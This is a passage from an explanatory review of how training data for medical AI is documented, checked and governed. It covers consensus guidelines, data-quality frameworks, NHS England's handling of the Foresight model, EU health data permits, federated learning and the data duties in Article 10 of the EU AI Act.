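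Even a unanimous vote shows only that the panel believes an item will help. Experts can share a mistaken assumption, just as the retina specialists' majority vote missed cases of eye disease. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired voters may accept most items without much thought and forceful speakers may sway a meeting. A panel can also ask for information that hospitals do not have. *National centre for healthy ageing data platform* describes an Australian project that combined Delphi workshops with an audit of more than 800,000 patients' records. Tobacco use was poorly recorded, while the items hospitals had to report to the health department had the highest quality.

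### STANDING Together's 29 recommendations

The project began in December 2021 with funding to tackle racial and ethnic bias. It broadened its scope because the characteristics that affect health, such as caste, differ between countries. A research team drafted 30 items from a survey and a review of existing standards, with oversight from 23 experts and a committee of 12 patients and members of the public.

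In autumn 2022, 194 people completed the first online round and 106 completed the second. A public consultation then produced another item, and 71 people voted on it the following spring. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England. They considered the 31 existing items and a new one, removed three and approved the other 29.

The online voters came from 25 countries. On average across the three rounds, 30.5% were computer or data scientists, 20.5% were healthcare professionals, 15.6% were members of the public and 7.5% were experts in policy, regulation or law. Computer and data scientists therefore outnumbered healthcare professionals by about three to two and policy experts by about four to one. Alderman and colleagues point out that running the project mostly online and in English will have excluded some people.

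Eighteen of the recommendations are for curators, the people who build and document datasets. The table applies some of them to the hospital dataset for predicting patient deterioration.

| Subject | What the curator would need to record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the hospital built the dataset, who paid, any competing interests and any uses to avoid |
| Changes over time | When the ward changed its monitors, and any changes in treatment or recording habits |
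| Patients' characteristics | Who recorded ethnicity, whether anyone merged categories, and how many entries are "unknown" or "other" |
| Missing data | What share of blood tests is missing, the likely reasons, differences between groups, and how the team handled the gaps |
| Measurement bias | That pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin |
| Labels | Who chose intensive-care transfers as a sign of deterioration, and how a shortage of beds might distort them |
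| Altered data | Which values the team changed or generated, why and how |

The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to develop or test AI systems. They should decide in advance which groups of patients the system might serve badly, report its performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty, and look for problems in other groups too. They should plan how to monitor and reduce any risks they find.

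Some of this information could endanger patients. A record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison in some countries, so the recommendations allow curators to publish group totals instead of individual entries.

The recommendations have no pass mark. Curators who cannot meet a recommendation should say so and explain why, and Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat such honesty as a strength. This is sensible, because curators who expect to be punished for gaps have a reason to hide them. But it also means a curator can satisfy the item on missing data by writing that the causes are unknown. Regulators and funders can make the recommendations compulsory, but they would have to decide for themselves how much missing information is too much.

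### Two broader guidelines and the role of companies

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) makes 30 recommendations covering a medical AI system from design to monitoring, not only its data. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries produced them over two years. Clinicians, data scientists and engineers from five European medical imaging projects wrote the first draft in six groups of three. A panel of 72 then rated 55 proposals. Those with more than 90% agreement went forward for discussion, while the organisers dropped those that drew considerable criticism, particularly proposals for specific methods. Later, 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, reviewed the list.

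Dropping the specific proposals probably made agreement easier, but general advice is harder to check. For example, the main requirement for training data originally called for "diverse, heterogeneous data", but many experts found "heterogeneous" ambiguous and preferred "representative". The two aims can conflict. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a representative sample of 1,000 includes about 20 of them, which may be too few for a model to learn from. A team that wants the model to work for that group may need to collect more of its records than a representative sample would contain. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that FUTURE-AI also emphasises identifying sources of variation in the data and managing the risks they create.

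The Coalition for Health AI, a US nonprofit, took a less formal approach to its Responsible AI Guide. According to *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025), the coalition surveyed people from more than 100 organisations in 2023 and 2024 and brought together over 60 experts, including clinicians, patient advocates, regulators and data scientists. Its working groups also included large and small technology firms. The groups sought broad agreement instead of a fixed percentage of votes, and their chairs could make the final recommendation when members disagreed. The coalition's original outline of an AI project had no separate stage for data. Data engineers objected, so the coalition set up a new working group and added a data stage.

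Companies that sell medical AI have an interest in weak standards, and here they helped write the standards that customers may use to judge them. The coalition is not the only case, since employees of Google, Roche Diagnostics and the medical AI company Harrison.ai also helped write STANDING Together.

Elmore and colleagues argue that organisations are more likely to adopt guidelines that reflect their own concerns and expertise, and that practical experience makes guidelines more workable. They add that the US has no binding rules for healthcare AI like those that protect people in medical research, so public and private bodies have to set expectations together. They are not neutral, since they have all volunteered for the coalition. One is now its chief executive, and another works for Verily, a health technology company.

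Their argument is a good reason to consult companies, but it does not show that companies need a vote. A coalition could take companies' evidence and reserve the final decision for people with nothing to sell. It is also unclear how much taking part encourages adoption, since developers and health systems complained after the Guide came out that it was too complex to adopt easily. That complaint does suggest, though, that companies had not written themselves an easy standard.

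Unpaid work may give companies a less visible advantage. The coalition relied on volunteers, and one person it approached declined partly because the work was unpaid. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings, which a small patients' group may be unable to do. Alderman and colleagues published each item's voting results and changes of wording, which makes undue influence easier to spot because outsiders can at least see where a requirement became weaker.

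### Checking the data as well as the description

A thoroughly described dataset can still contain bad data. The METRIC framework lists what a team should examine in the data themselves. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* by reviewing 120 studies rather than holding a vote. They found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality and grouped them into 15 dimensions in five clusters.

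| Cluster | What it covers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Errors by devices and people, missing values, trustworthiness of the source | Staff round a blood pressure of 121/82 to 120/80 |
| Timeliness | Whether the data are recent enough and reflect current knowledge | A model of today's heart risk uses 20-year-old cholesterol readings |
| Representativeness | Variety of patients and sources, amount of data, balance between outcomes | A model for all ages has no training patients under 30 |
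| Informativeness | Clarity, duplication, usefulness of variables, meaning of missing values | A missing cholesterol test may mean that the doctor saw little risk |
| Consistency | Formats, contradictions, differences between groups or periods | A scan shows an abnormal left kidney in a patient who had already donated it |

Teams have to judge whether a dataset suits a particular purpose. A dataset without children may be fine for a model that hospitals will use only on adults. Some noise in the training data can help, because a model trained on carefully taken measurements may fail on a busy ward where readings are less precise. Schwabe and colleagues do not explain how to measure the 15 dimensions or what level of quality is sufficient, so clinicians and engineers have to work that out together.

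Marteau, Hornback and colleagues (2025), in *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data*, turned a few of these ideas into automated checks at Shriners Children's, a network of more than 22 hospitals in North America. They first moved its research database to a newer version of OMOP, a common format for health records, and ran a standard set of quality checks before and after. The share of checks passed rose from 84.78% to 88.88% overall, and from 80.73% to 88.09% for checks on whether the data fitted the format. These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers ran more checks after the move than before. Some data were still in the wrong table, such as observations filed as procedures, and many fields in the new format were empty.

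They then looked for three problems from the METRIC framework. The first was missing data, which varied slightly between hospitals and so did not seem random. However, their measure counted zeros as missing, and a zero can be a real answer, such as a pain score of 0.

The second concerned the 2015 change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of an international system of medical codes. Only about half of the ICD-9 procedure codes shared a standard OMOP code with an ICD-10 procedure code. A model could therefore treat the same operation as two different ones, depending on when it took place.

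Finally, the mix of data differed between hospitals, probably because they specialise in different conditions. The study improved the database's format but does not report fixing the gaps or the mismatched codes.

Clinicians contributed most to a smaller project on craniofacial microsomia, a condition in which a child's ear and jaw are underdeveloped. They helped select the patients and explained that one operation can generate several procedure codes. An engineer who counted codes would have overestimated the number of operations, and a format check would not have caught the mistake because each code was valid.

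The researchers also used these patients' data to test whether standard codes improved a model that identified children with a psychiatric diagnosis. The average AUC was 0.713 with the hospitals' original codes and 0.700 with the standard ones, and it fell when the researchers merged codes into broader groups. Standard codes make it easier for hospitals to combine their data, but they did not make this model more accurate. The test was narrow and did not compare models trained before and after the quality work.

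Hospitals should be careful when comparing their pass rates, because they may run different numbers of checks. Marteau and colleagues found that a European network improved its scores more than Shriners did, but its members ran an average of 881 checks, compared with 1,798 at Shriners.

### What datasets and approved products disclose

Curators can document a dataset by filling in one of several published templates. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks STANDING Together's recommendations for curators into 51 pieces of information and checks five templates against them. Healthsheet, the only one of the five designed for health data, covered 29 pieces (57%). Data Card, a more general template from Google, covered the fewest, with 16 (31%). Thirteen pieces, including competing interests and bias introduced by labelling, appeared in none of the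 five templates.

Few people fill in the templates. Heinke and colleagues found 260 completed ones, but only 18 were for health data: 11 Datasheets, four Dataset Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and one Data Card. They searched papers that cited the templates up to March 2024 and the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2024, so they missed documents that companies and hospitals kept private. The search also ended before STANDING Together published its recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health* that December, so it doesn't measure their effect.

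The work involved is one likely reason for the low use. When Heinke and colleagues completed a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, it took more than 15 people over two months. In their survey of 29 people who produce or use health data, users rated the templates useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. But goodwill may not be enough to get curators to complete them, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

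Companies also disclose little about the AI products that regulators have approved. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, an earlier audit of 14 medical AI products, found that only five had public information on where their training data came from, and only three on how people had labelled it.

More recent audits have focused on the patients used for testing. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the official package inserts for 20 radiology products approved in Japan by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and ethnicity or nationality of the patients in the tests of the software on its own, and 16 gave only the number of cases. One lung-nodule detector's figures came from just 36 cases. Three products had separate results for different makes of scanner, but none had them for men and women.

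Public disclosure about AI medical devices is also poor in the US. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that public documents omitted the test patients' demographics for 95.5% of the devices it examined and an assessment of bias for 91.3%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had summaries that included race or ethnicity.

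Regulators may have seen more than these documents contain, so a missing figure does not prove that a company skipped the test. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the product usually cannot see the regulator's file, so it has no easy way to tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

None of these audits tested whether disclosure leads to better models. The STANDING Together team tried out its draft on existing datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and mammography, which could show whether the items were usable but not whether they changed what developers built. Researchers could test the effect on models fairly simply by giving several teams the same dataset, providing full documentation to only half of them, and comparing the teams' choices of patients and variables and their models' performance for each patient group.

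Disclosure may sometimes achieve little, judging by the algorithm that used cost to measure patients' needs. Cost was the standard target for such tools, so documenting it would have surprised nobody. Even results broken down by race might have looked fair if they covered only cost. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, curators should flag substitute measures such as cost as a high risk for bias, but the warning would have helped only if it reached someone who could still change the target.

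## Deciding who may train models on patient records

An engineer who judges a dataset suitable from its description still needs permission to use the records. Whoever gives permission also decides what she may use them for and what she may take away, including whether she may take the model she trains on them.

### From application to approved results

NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) in England, holds records on almost everyone in the country. Researchers who want to use them go through several steps, and different people control each one.

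| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A university or hospital states its purpose and lists the records it needs | The applicant |
| Legal basis | The applicant shows which law permits the use, and whether it has patients' consent or an official exemption | The data controller chooses the basis; the Health Research Authority can grant exemptions for research |
| Review | The Advisory Group for Data examines the application | Nobody, because the group only advises |
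| Approval | NHS England accepts or refuses | Its senior information risk owner |
| Analysis | Approved researchers work in a secure environment, a computer system from which they cannot copy records | NHS England |
| Release | A member of NHS staff checks the results before they leave | NHS England |

The data controller is the person or body legally responsible for deciding why and how personal data are used. A project can have several.

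The Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the group considered six requests from outside bodies on 5 June. It supported two, supported one with conditions and did not support the other three as they stood.

One of the three came from a Leeds hospital trust that wanted to study deaths after a heart-valve procedure. The trust described the work as research in its application, but NHS England called it "service evaluation" in its assessment form. The difference mattered because the trust had not sought ethical review or involved patients, on the grounds that it was only evaluating a service. It also planned to ignore patients' opt-outs, which may be allowed for an audit but not for research.

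Another request was for a study of deaths among former footballers. The group doubted that the applicant could reliably match the players to their health records, so it proposed a trial run in which NHS England would do the matching and send back only statistics on how well it had worked. The third request came from a doctoral student who wanted a copy of sensitive data about NHS staff. The group asked why the student needed every field and why they could not use the secure environment.

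These are good questions, but the group cannot insist on answers. At the same meeting, NHS England told it about changes to two other agreements that the risk owner had already approved. The group is therefore consulted but has no right to decide. Its membership also limits what it can notice. In June 2025 its independent members included lay advisers and specialists in ethics, information governance and statistics, but none sat as a clinician. NHS England was recruiting one, and the Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 2026 list a GP (family doctor).

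The last step is easiest to follow for ordinary statistics. *Symptom clusters in Long COVID in the UK* (2026) used survey records that only accredited researchers can see, inside a secure service run by the Office for National Statistics. The researchers could publish their code and the results the office had cleared, but not the records.

### Why a trained model is hard to check

Someone checking a table of patient data looks for counts small enough to identify a person. If a table shows that one woman in a particular village has HIV, the checker removes that figure or merges the village with its neighbours. A large model can't be checked this way because none of its millions or billions of numbers belongs to a particular patient, but it may still have memorised some of its training records.

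Removing names does not stop someone from identifying a patient, because each patient's medical events stay linked to one another. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator by the campaign group medConfidential, gives the example of a woman who has given birth at least three times. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them can find the rest of her history.

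Suppose someone enters those dates into a model that predicts patients' next medical events, and it predicts depression. The model may have memorised her record, or depression may simply be common among mothers with similar histories. To work out which, the checker can test whether the model is more accurate for patients who were in its training data than for similar patients who were not. Even if this test finds no sign of memorisation, a more sophisticated one could still detect it.

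Engineers can also limit memorisation during training. The best-known guarantee is differential privacy, which in its simplest form requires that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one patient, M is the training procedure, S is any set of models it might produce, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a patient can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The procedure achieves this by adding random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy most for patients with rare conditions. Choosing ε therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up and for which patients, and engineers should not make that decision alone.

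Luc Rocher, a data-privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, said that protecting privacy in powerful generative models is an "open, unsolved scientific problem", according to ZME Science. Rocher wanted such models to stay under strict NHS control.

Even a model's predictions can reveal patient records. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested forecasts of assessments in a German intensive care unit. One of the methods it compared repeats the patient's latest recorded values. The researchers published their code but withheld the individual predictions, because that method's predictions would have disclosed patient data.

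The safest choice is to keep the model in the secure environment and release only what researchers learn from it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can do all their safety testing there. Keeping the model there protects patients well, but hospitals outside the environment cannot use it or test it on their own patients. It also makes the work hard to repeat. When the Advisory Group for Data reviewed several projects on 12 June 2025, it warned that the data used to train their models would not be readily available after the research programme ended.

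### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

Those projects belonged to the same programme as Foresight, the largest British test of these rules so far. Foresight works like a phone's autocomplete, but it predicts medical events instead of words. Researchers at King's College London and University College London built the original version from hospital records. *Foresight* (2022) describes how software turned doctors' notes into coded events, and how the model learned from these to forecast later diagnoses, treatments and findings. Five clinicians tested the model on simulated patients.

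The national version was much larger, using de-identified records of about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. In Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, the researchers said national data would represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. This is a serious argument for using everyone's records, since no single hospital has enough of these patients. When the researchers announced the pilot on 7 May 2025, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project, stressed that the model and the data would stay under NHS control.

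But NHS England had collected some of the records from GPs during the pandemic on the condition that they be used only for purposes related to Covid-19. The researchers' slides for *UK AI 2025* (2025) noted that the data were then available only for Covid-19 research.

Foresight used a pandemic-era agreement between NHS England and a consortium of researchers instead of going through the usual review. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the consortium. The consortium's own board decided whether to approve each new project, according to rules quoted by medConfidential. A faster route made sense in an emergency, but this one was still open after the emergency had ended, when work on Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential.

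On 15 May 2025, a week after the announcement, NHS England told the Advisory Group for Data (2025) that this use of the data was "novel" and that it was examining the governance of such projects. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) complained soon afterwards. David Wrigley of the BMA said they had not known that the model was learning from GP records gathered for studies of Covid-19, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The two bodies' joint committee on GP computer systems asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in an RCGP (2025) statement that GPs are themselves data controllers and want to be sure nobody uses the data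 beyond its agreed scope.

NHS England paused the project in early June while its data protection officer investigated, but it did not accept that anyone had broken the rules. Its spokesperson said that approved researchers had worked in the secure environment under a data sharing agreement that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

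NHS England and the GPs could both be right. The Advisory Group for Data's minutes list two reviews by the GP group, in June 2020 and July 2021. If Foresight began in 2023, those reviews covered the agreement but not its use for Foresight. A joint decision about a dataset can become outdated when people keep relying on it for projects that nobody had in mind when it was made.

#### What counts as Covid-19 research

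The dispute is also about whether Foresight was Covid-19 research. In a case study, NHS England described the model's aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that could cover almost any illness since 2020. In the same document, it hoped to extend the model beyond Covid-19 later.

NHS England had barred new projects under the agreement, but the consortium was already reviewing eight others. NHS England sent these to the Advisory Group for Data, which had to decide whether each was related closely enough to Covid-19. On 12 June the group supported four, and a majority of its members did not support the other four, although medConfidential wrote in its complaint that most of the eight were rejected. The group supported a study of how patients with an irregular heartbeat used healthcare before and after the pandemic. It did not support a study of emergency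 dental visits because Covid-19 was not central enough to it, although two members disagreed.

The reviewers disagreed even though these were ordinary studies with written aims. A general model is much harder to judge because it learns to predict thousands of kinds of event, and its users can choose the question later. Limiting the purpose of the training does little unless someone also controls what people may ask the finished model. According to their slides, the researchers had accepted such a limit, because the agreement that covered the data also covered the model and its predictions.

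Patients had little say. The GP data excluded those who had refused to share their records, but ZME Science reports that the opt-out did not cover other sources, such as hospital visits. It adds that nobody can remove a person's record from the model once it is trained. In principle the team could retrain the model without that record, but doing so for every objection would be very expensive.

#### Where the project stands

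According to medConfidential, Foresight was still on hold in late 2026 and the team had not submitted it for approval. The outcome of the official inquiries is less clear. NHS England gave the Advisory Group for Data (2025) an update in August 2025, but in a confidential session. In September, the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model but withheld part of the information (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

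The fullest account comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, an angry post about a different project by a group that had itself complained to the ICO. According to the post, the ICO investigated after a complaint from the BMA, and HDR UK responded that it was not a data controller and that NHS England had made all the decisions. The post says the ICO agreed and the complaint went no further. The ICO's report does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check this account or see what the ICO thought of NHS England's own conduct.

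The campaigners say that the researchers have since contradicted HDR UK's defence. In August 2026 the team published a preprint that, according to medConfidential, credits a senior figure at HDR UK with coordinating approvals and directs requests for the data to the data science centre. This shows that the centre had an important role, but not that it had the right to grant approvals. The list of data controllers adds to the confusion, because it names 16 universities but neither HDR UK nor NHS England, which the regulator reportedly held responsible. If the people involved had agreed at the start who could approve a project, the regulator would not have had to work it out afterwards.

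The preprint also shows that people outside the team knew little about the model's performance. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers say they had trained several versions and run initial tests before the pause, but had not yet asked to export the results. Ministers and NHS England had praised the project's potential without any cleared results to support their praise. Because of the pause, nobody can yet say whether records from the whole country improve predictions for the rare groups that the researchers hoped to help.

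Another platform for GP data, OpenSAFELY, asked for permission before expanding beyond Covid-19 research. Notes from its oversight board show that in June 2025 it was still waiting for NHS England to finish the necessary work, while interest in Covid-19 studies declined (OpenSAFELY, 2025). The wait delayed useful research, but it meant that GPs heard about the change beforehand, when NHS England wrote to practices in May.

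Ministers can also change the conditions on data after doctors have supplied it. *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, by the campaign group medConfidential, describes a 2026 direction that lets UK Biobank, a large research database, receive GP records collected for the pandemic. GPs could not refuse because NHS England already had the records. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, warns in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* of a proposed shift in control over patient records from clinicians to politicians.

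The government has meanwhile been consulting GPs. NHS England's *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers* (2026) describes a programme due to run from April to September. It was to include a survey and webinar for 400 to 500 people, eight hours of discussion for 110 and a final online meeting of 40 to write recommendations. The BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential attended the steering group, according to NHS England's *Steering group minutes June 2026* (2026). This is a much more careful consultation than Foresight received, but the GPs who take part will not have a vote on what happens to the data.

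### The European Union's permits

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, requires each member state to have at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may reuse health records. Once a body approves a request, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. A hospital can point out that some of the data contain trade secrets, but its doctors cannot refuse a request because they dislike its purpose.

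An application works roughly like this:

1. The applicant describes the purpose, the data it needs and why anonymous data would not be enough, if it wants records that still link each patient's events.
2. The access body checks the purpose against lists of permitted and forbidden uses.
3. It normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more if the case is complex.
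4. If it grants a permit, the data holders generally have three months to supply the records.
5. The applicant analyses them in a secure environment and can take out only data that are not personal.
6. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

The permitted purposes explicitly include training and testing AI systems for healthcare, along with health research, public health and official statistics. Nobody may use the data to advertise, to make decisions that harm the people it describes, or to offer them worse insurance terms. An engineer at a company can apply on the same terms as one at a university, because access depends on the purpose.

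This would have settled part of the Foresight dispute, because nobody would have needed to argue that training a general medical model counted as Covid-19 research. But if only non-personal data may leave the secure environment, the access body still has to check the model and decide whether one that may have memorised patients' data counts as personal data.

Patients can opt out without giving a reason and can change their minds later. An opt-out affects only permits granted afterwards, so a patient's records stay in any project that already has a permit. Countries can also make exceptions to the opt-out for some important public purposes, such as protecting against serious threats to health.

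The system is not yet running. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt many of the detailed rules. Most of the provisions on reuse apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from March 2031. Until then, researchers depend on national arrangements. Finland, for example, has had a central permit authority, Findata, since 2020. The 27 countries may not interpret the same list of purposes in the same way, since even a single English advisory group could not agree on what counted as Covid-19 research.

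### Giving the public a part in the decision

An access committee usually asks whether a project is lawful and secure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, wanted applicants to consider whom their systems might harm as well. In 2022 it designed an algorithmic impact assessment for companies and researchers who wanted images from a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform. The process had seven steps:

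1. The applicant's team writes down what its system is for, who would use it, and what could go wrong and for whom.
2. The platform's staff filter out applications that are incomplete or unsuitable.
3. The team presents its plans at a workshop, where patients and members of the public discuss possible harms and benefits.
4. The team revises its assessment in response.
5. A data access committee reads the assessment with the rest of the application and decides whether to release the images.
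6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The team updates it as the system changes.

Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train a model that identifies which emergency patients can wait. A patient at the workshop might ask what happens to someone who cannot lie or stand still for a good image. The engineers could then plan to collect more images of frail patients, or design the model not to rank poor-quality images. Either change would be much cheaper before training than after a hospital had bought the product.

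The design's main strength is that the workshop comes early enough to change the project. But the participants only advise, while the applicant decides how to respond and the committee decides whether that response is good enough. An applicant could also treat the assessment as practice in writing persuasive answers, particularly if the committee rarely refused anyone.

The government announced a trial in 2022, covering the new platform and an existing database of Covid-19 chest images. No completed assessment seems to have been published since. Publication was one of the steps, so probably no applicant completed the full process. The design therefore remains a reasonable proposal, with no evidence that it changes what developers build or which applications succeed.

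INSIGHT, a research hub for eye data led by Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, gives the public a continuing role instead of one workshop per project. Patients and other members of the public sit on its Data Trust Advisory Board, which reviews applications to use the data and advises on whether each use is appropriate. People who see many applications can compare a company's proposal with earlier ones and learn which promises to question. But they may also get used to the hub's way of thinking, whereas a new group of patients would ask more naive questions, some of them useful.

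The board's influence is hard to tell because there seems to be no public record of its advice as detailed as the Advisory Group for Data's minutes, which give the group's objections and sometimes the split among its members. A list of approved projects would not show which proposals the board stopped or improved. A hub that wants to show that its public members matter could publish the changes they asked for and when the hospital overruled them.

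### Training a model without pooling the records

Hospitals can avoid some of these arguments by keeping their records where they are. In federated learning, the model travels instead:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the model's adjusted settings but not the records.
4. The coordinator averages the settings, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

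The usual average gives each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of patients:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ.

Here wₖ is the value of a setting after training at hospital k, nₖ is the number of patients at that hospital, and n is the total across all hospitals. Suppose three hospitals are training a simple sepsis model, and the setting determines how much a high temperature raises the predicted risk.

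| Hospital | Patients | Setting after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 1,000 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | | 0.61 |

The shared model treats a high temperature as a sign of sepsis, although at hospital C it counted slightly against sepsis. C may treat many transplant patients, whose medicines can suppress a fever. Or it may define sepsis differently, in which case two hospitals could send back conflicting settings for identical patients. An engineer with pooled records could look at C's cases to find out why, but the coordinator of a federated project sees only the setting C sent back, −0.2.

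The hospitals therefore need to agree on definitions before training starts, and clinicians at each one need to check that local records fit those definitions. The hospitals also have to agree on how much weight each of them gets. If each hospital counted equally, the setting would be about 0.37 instead of 0.61. Weighting by size is convenient for engineers, but it favours the largest hospital's patients. Equal weights helped the weaker of the two campuses in the HACHI project.

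Federated learning still leaves patients' privacy at risk. In experiments, researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send to the coordinator. Hospitals can encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their total, or add noise to them, but the finished model may still have memorised details from patients' records. Everyone who receives a copy then has a model that is hard to check for such details.

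People often object to how records are used rather than where they are held. Foresight's training data never left NHS England's secure environment, but the GPs complained because nobody had told them about the new purpose. A federated project could cause the same complaint at every participating hospital. For example, a hospital that agreed to help build a sepsis alarm might object if the coordinator later adapted the model to decide which patients should get the last intensive care bed.

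Responsibility is also harder to assign when no one has seen all the data. If the model misses sepsis at hospital C, the coordinator can blame C's labels, and C can blame a model average dominated by hospital A. Before the first round of training, the hospitals need a written agreement on who may approve a new use, who investigates errors and who can order the model's withdrawal. They should also decide what happens when a hospital leaves, since its patients' data will have helped train a model that the others want to keep.

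## What laws and regulators require of training data

A company with permission to train a model on patient records usually also needs a regulator's approval, or a certificate from a body the state has authorised to check medical devices, before it can sell the model to hospitals for diagnosis or treatment. Lawmakers set the requirements, and regulators or certifiers check whether products meet them. Some regulators run supervised trials to find out how a rule works on a real product. The people who write the rules take advice from clinicians and engineers and decide what a dataset's builders must be able to show about it, but few of them will ever see a particular hospital's data.

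### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed legal duties on training data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside check before sale. The table uses the amended text of July 2026, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, and applies each duty to the hospital model that predicts deterioration.

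| Duty | Task for an engineer | Task for a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Manage design choices | Record why the model uses hourly readings | Say whether hourly warnings would come soon enough to act on |
| Document how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, their original purpose | Trace each field to the system that produced it | Explain whether staff recorded it for care, billing or handover |
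| Manage labelling, cleaning, updating and merging | Log every step so that someone else can repeat it | Write the labelling rules and review a sample of changed values |
| State assumptions about what the data measure | Write down that a transfer to intensive care stands for deterioration | List the patients for whom it doesn't, such as those who waited for a bed |
| Assess whether the data are available, plentiful and suitable | Estimate how many cases the model needs | Judge whether past patients resemble those now on the ward |
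| Look for biases that could harm health, safety or rights | Compare errors and missing data between groups | Suggest which groups to compare and explain the differences |
| Detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Collect more records, reweight groups or change the target | Check that the remedy makes clinical sense |
| Identify gaps that prevent compliance | Count the missing groups and variables | Decide which gaps would make the model unsafe |
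| Use data that are relevant, representative enough, and as complete and free of errors as possible | Compare the dataset with the intended patients | Define who those patients are |
| Allow for the setting in which people will use the system | Test each type of ward or hospital separately | Point out local differences, such as a trauma unit |

Article 10 mentions neither engineers nor clinicians, so the division of labour between them is an interpretation of the article. A company could assign every task to engineers and still argue that it had complied.

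The duty to state assumptions is probably the most valuable. It would have required the developers of the algorithm that used cost to measure patients' needs to write down that assumption. A doctor who read it could have objected before anyone trained the model, but the article does not require a doctor to read the assumptions.

Several of the duties depend on terms that the law does not define, such as "sufficiently representative", for which it gives no figure. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, says the quality requirements also cover labels. But it is hard to define an error-free label for the Glasgow patients, because their eleven consultants often disagreed about how ill they were. Lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in such details, but the standards are late.

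In its short summary above the article, the European Commission says that datasets must be "free of errors", but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible". An engineer who read only the summary might delete every doubtful record to be safe, and so lose data on frail patients, whose records are most often incomplete.

Checking for bias may require data that a company would not otherwise hold, such as patients' ethnicity. The 2026 amendments moved the rule on this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, makers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend the permission to organisations that use such systems, which would include hospitals. They also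 let companies begin these checks before their other duties apply.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council say that the old limits and conditions still apply. Both can be right, because the same conditions now cover many more organisations, and someone has to check that each one complies.

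These requirements largely do not apply to research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could therefore run an experiment like HACHI without meeting any of the duties in the table. It would have to consider them if it wanted to turn the result into a product, but by then the team might have dispersed and nobody might remember why it had excluded certain patients.

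### One device under two laws

AI medical devices in the EU already have to meet the Medical Device Regulation or its counterpart for laboratory tests. These laws require clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale, but neither has an article on training data. A "notified body", an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must assess all but the lowest-risk devices.

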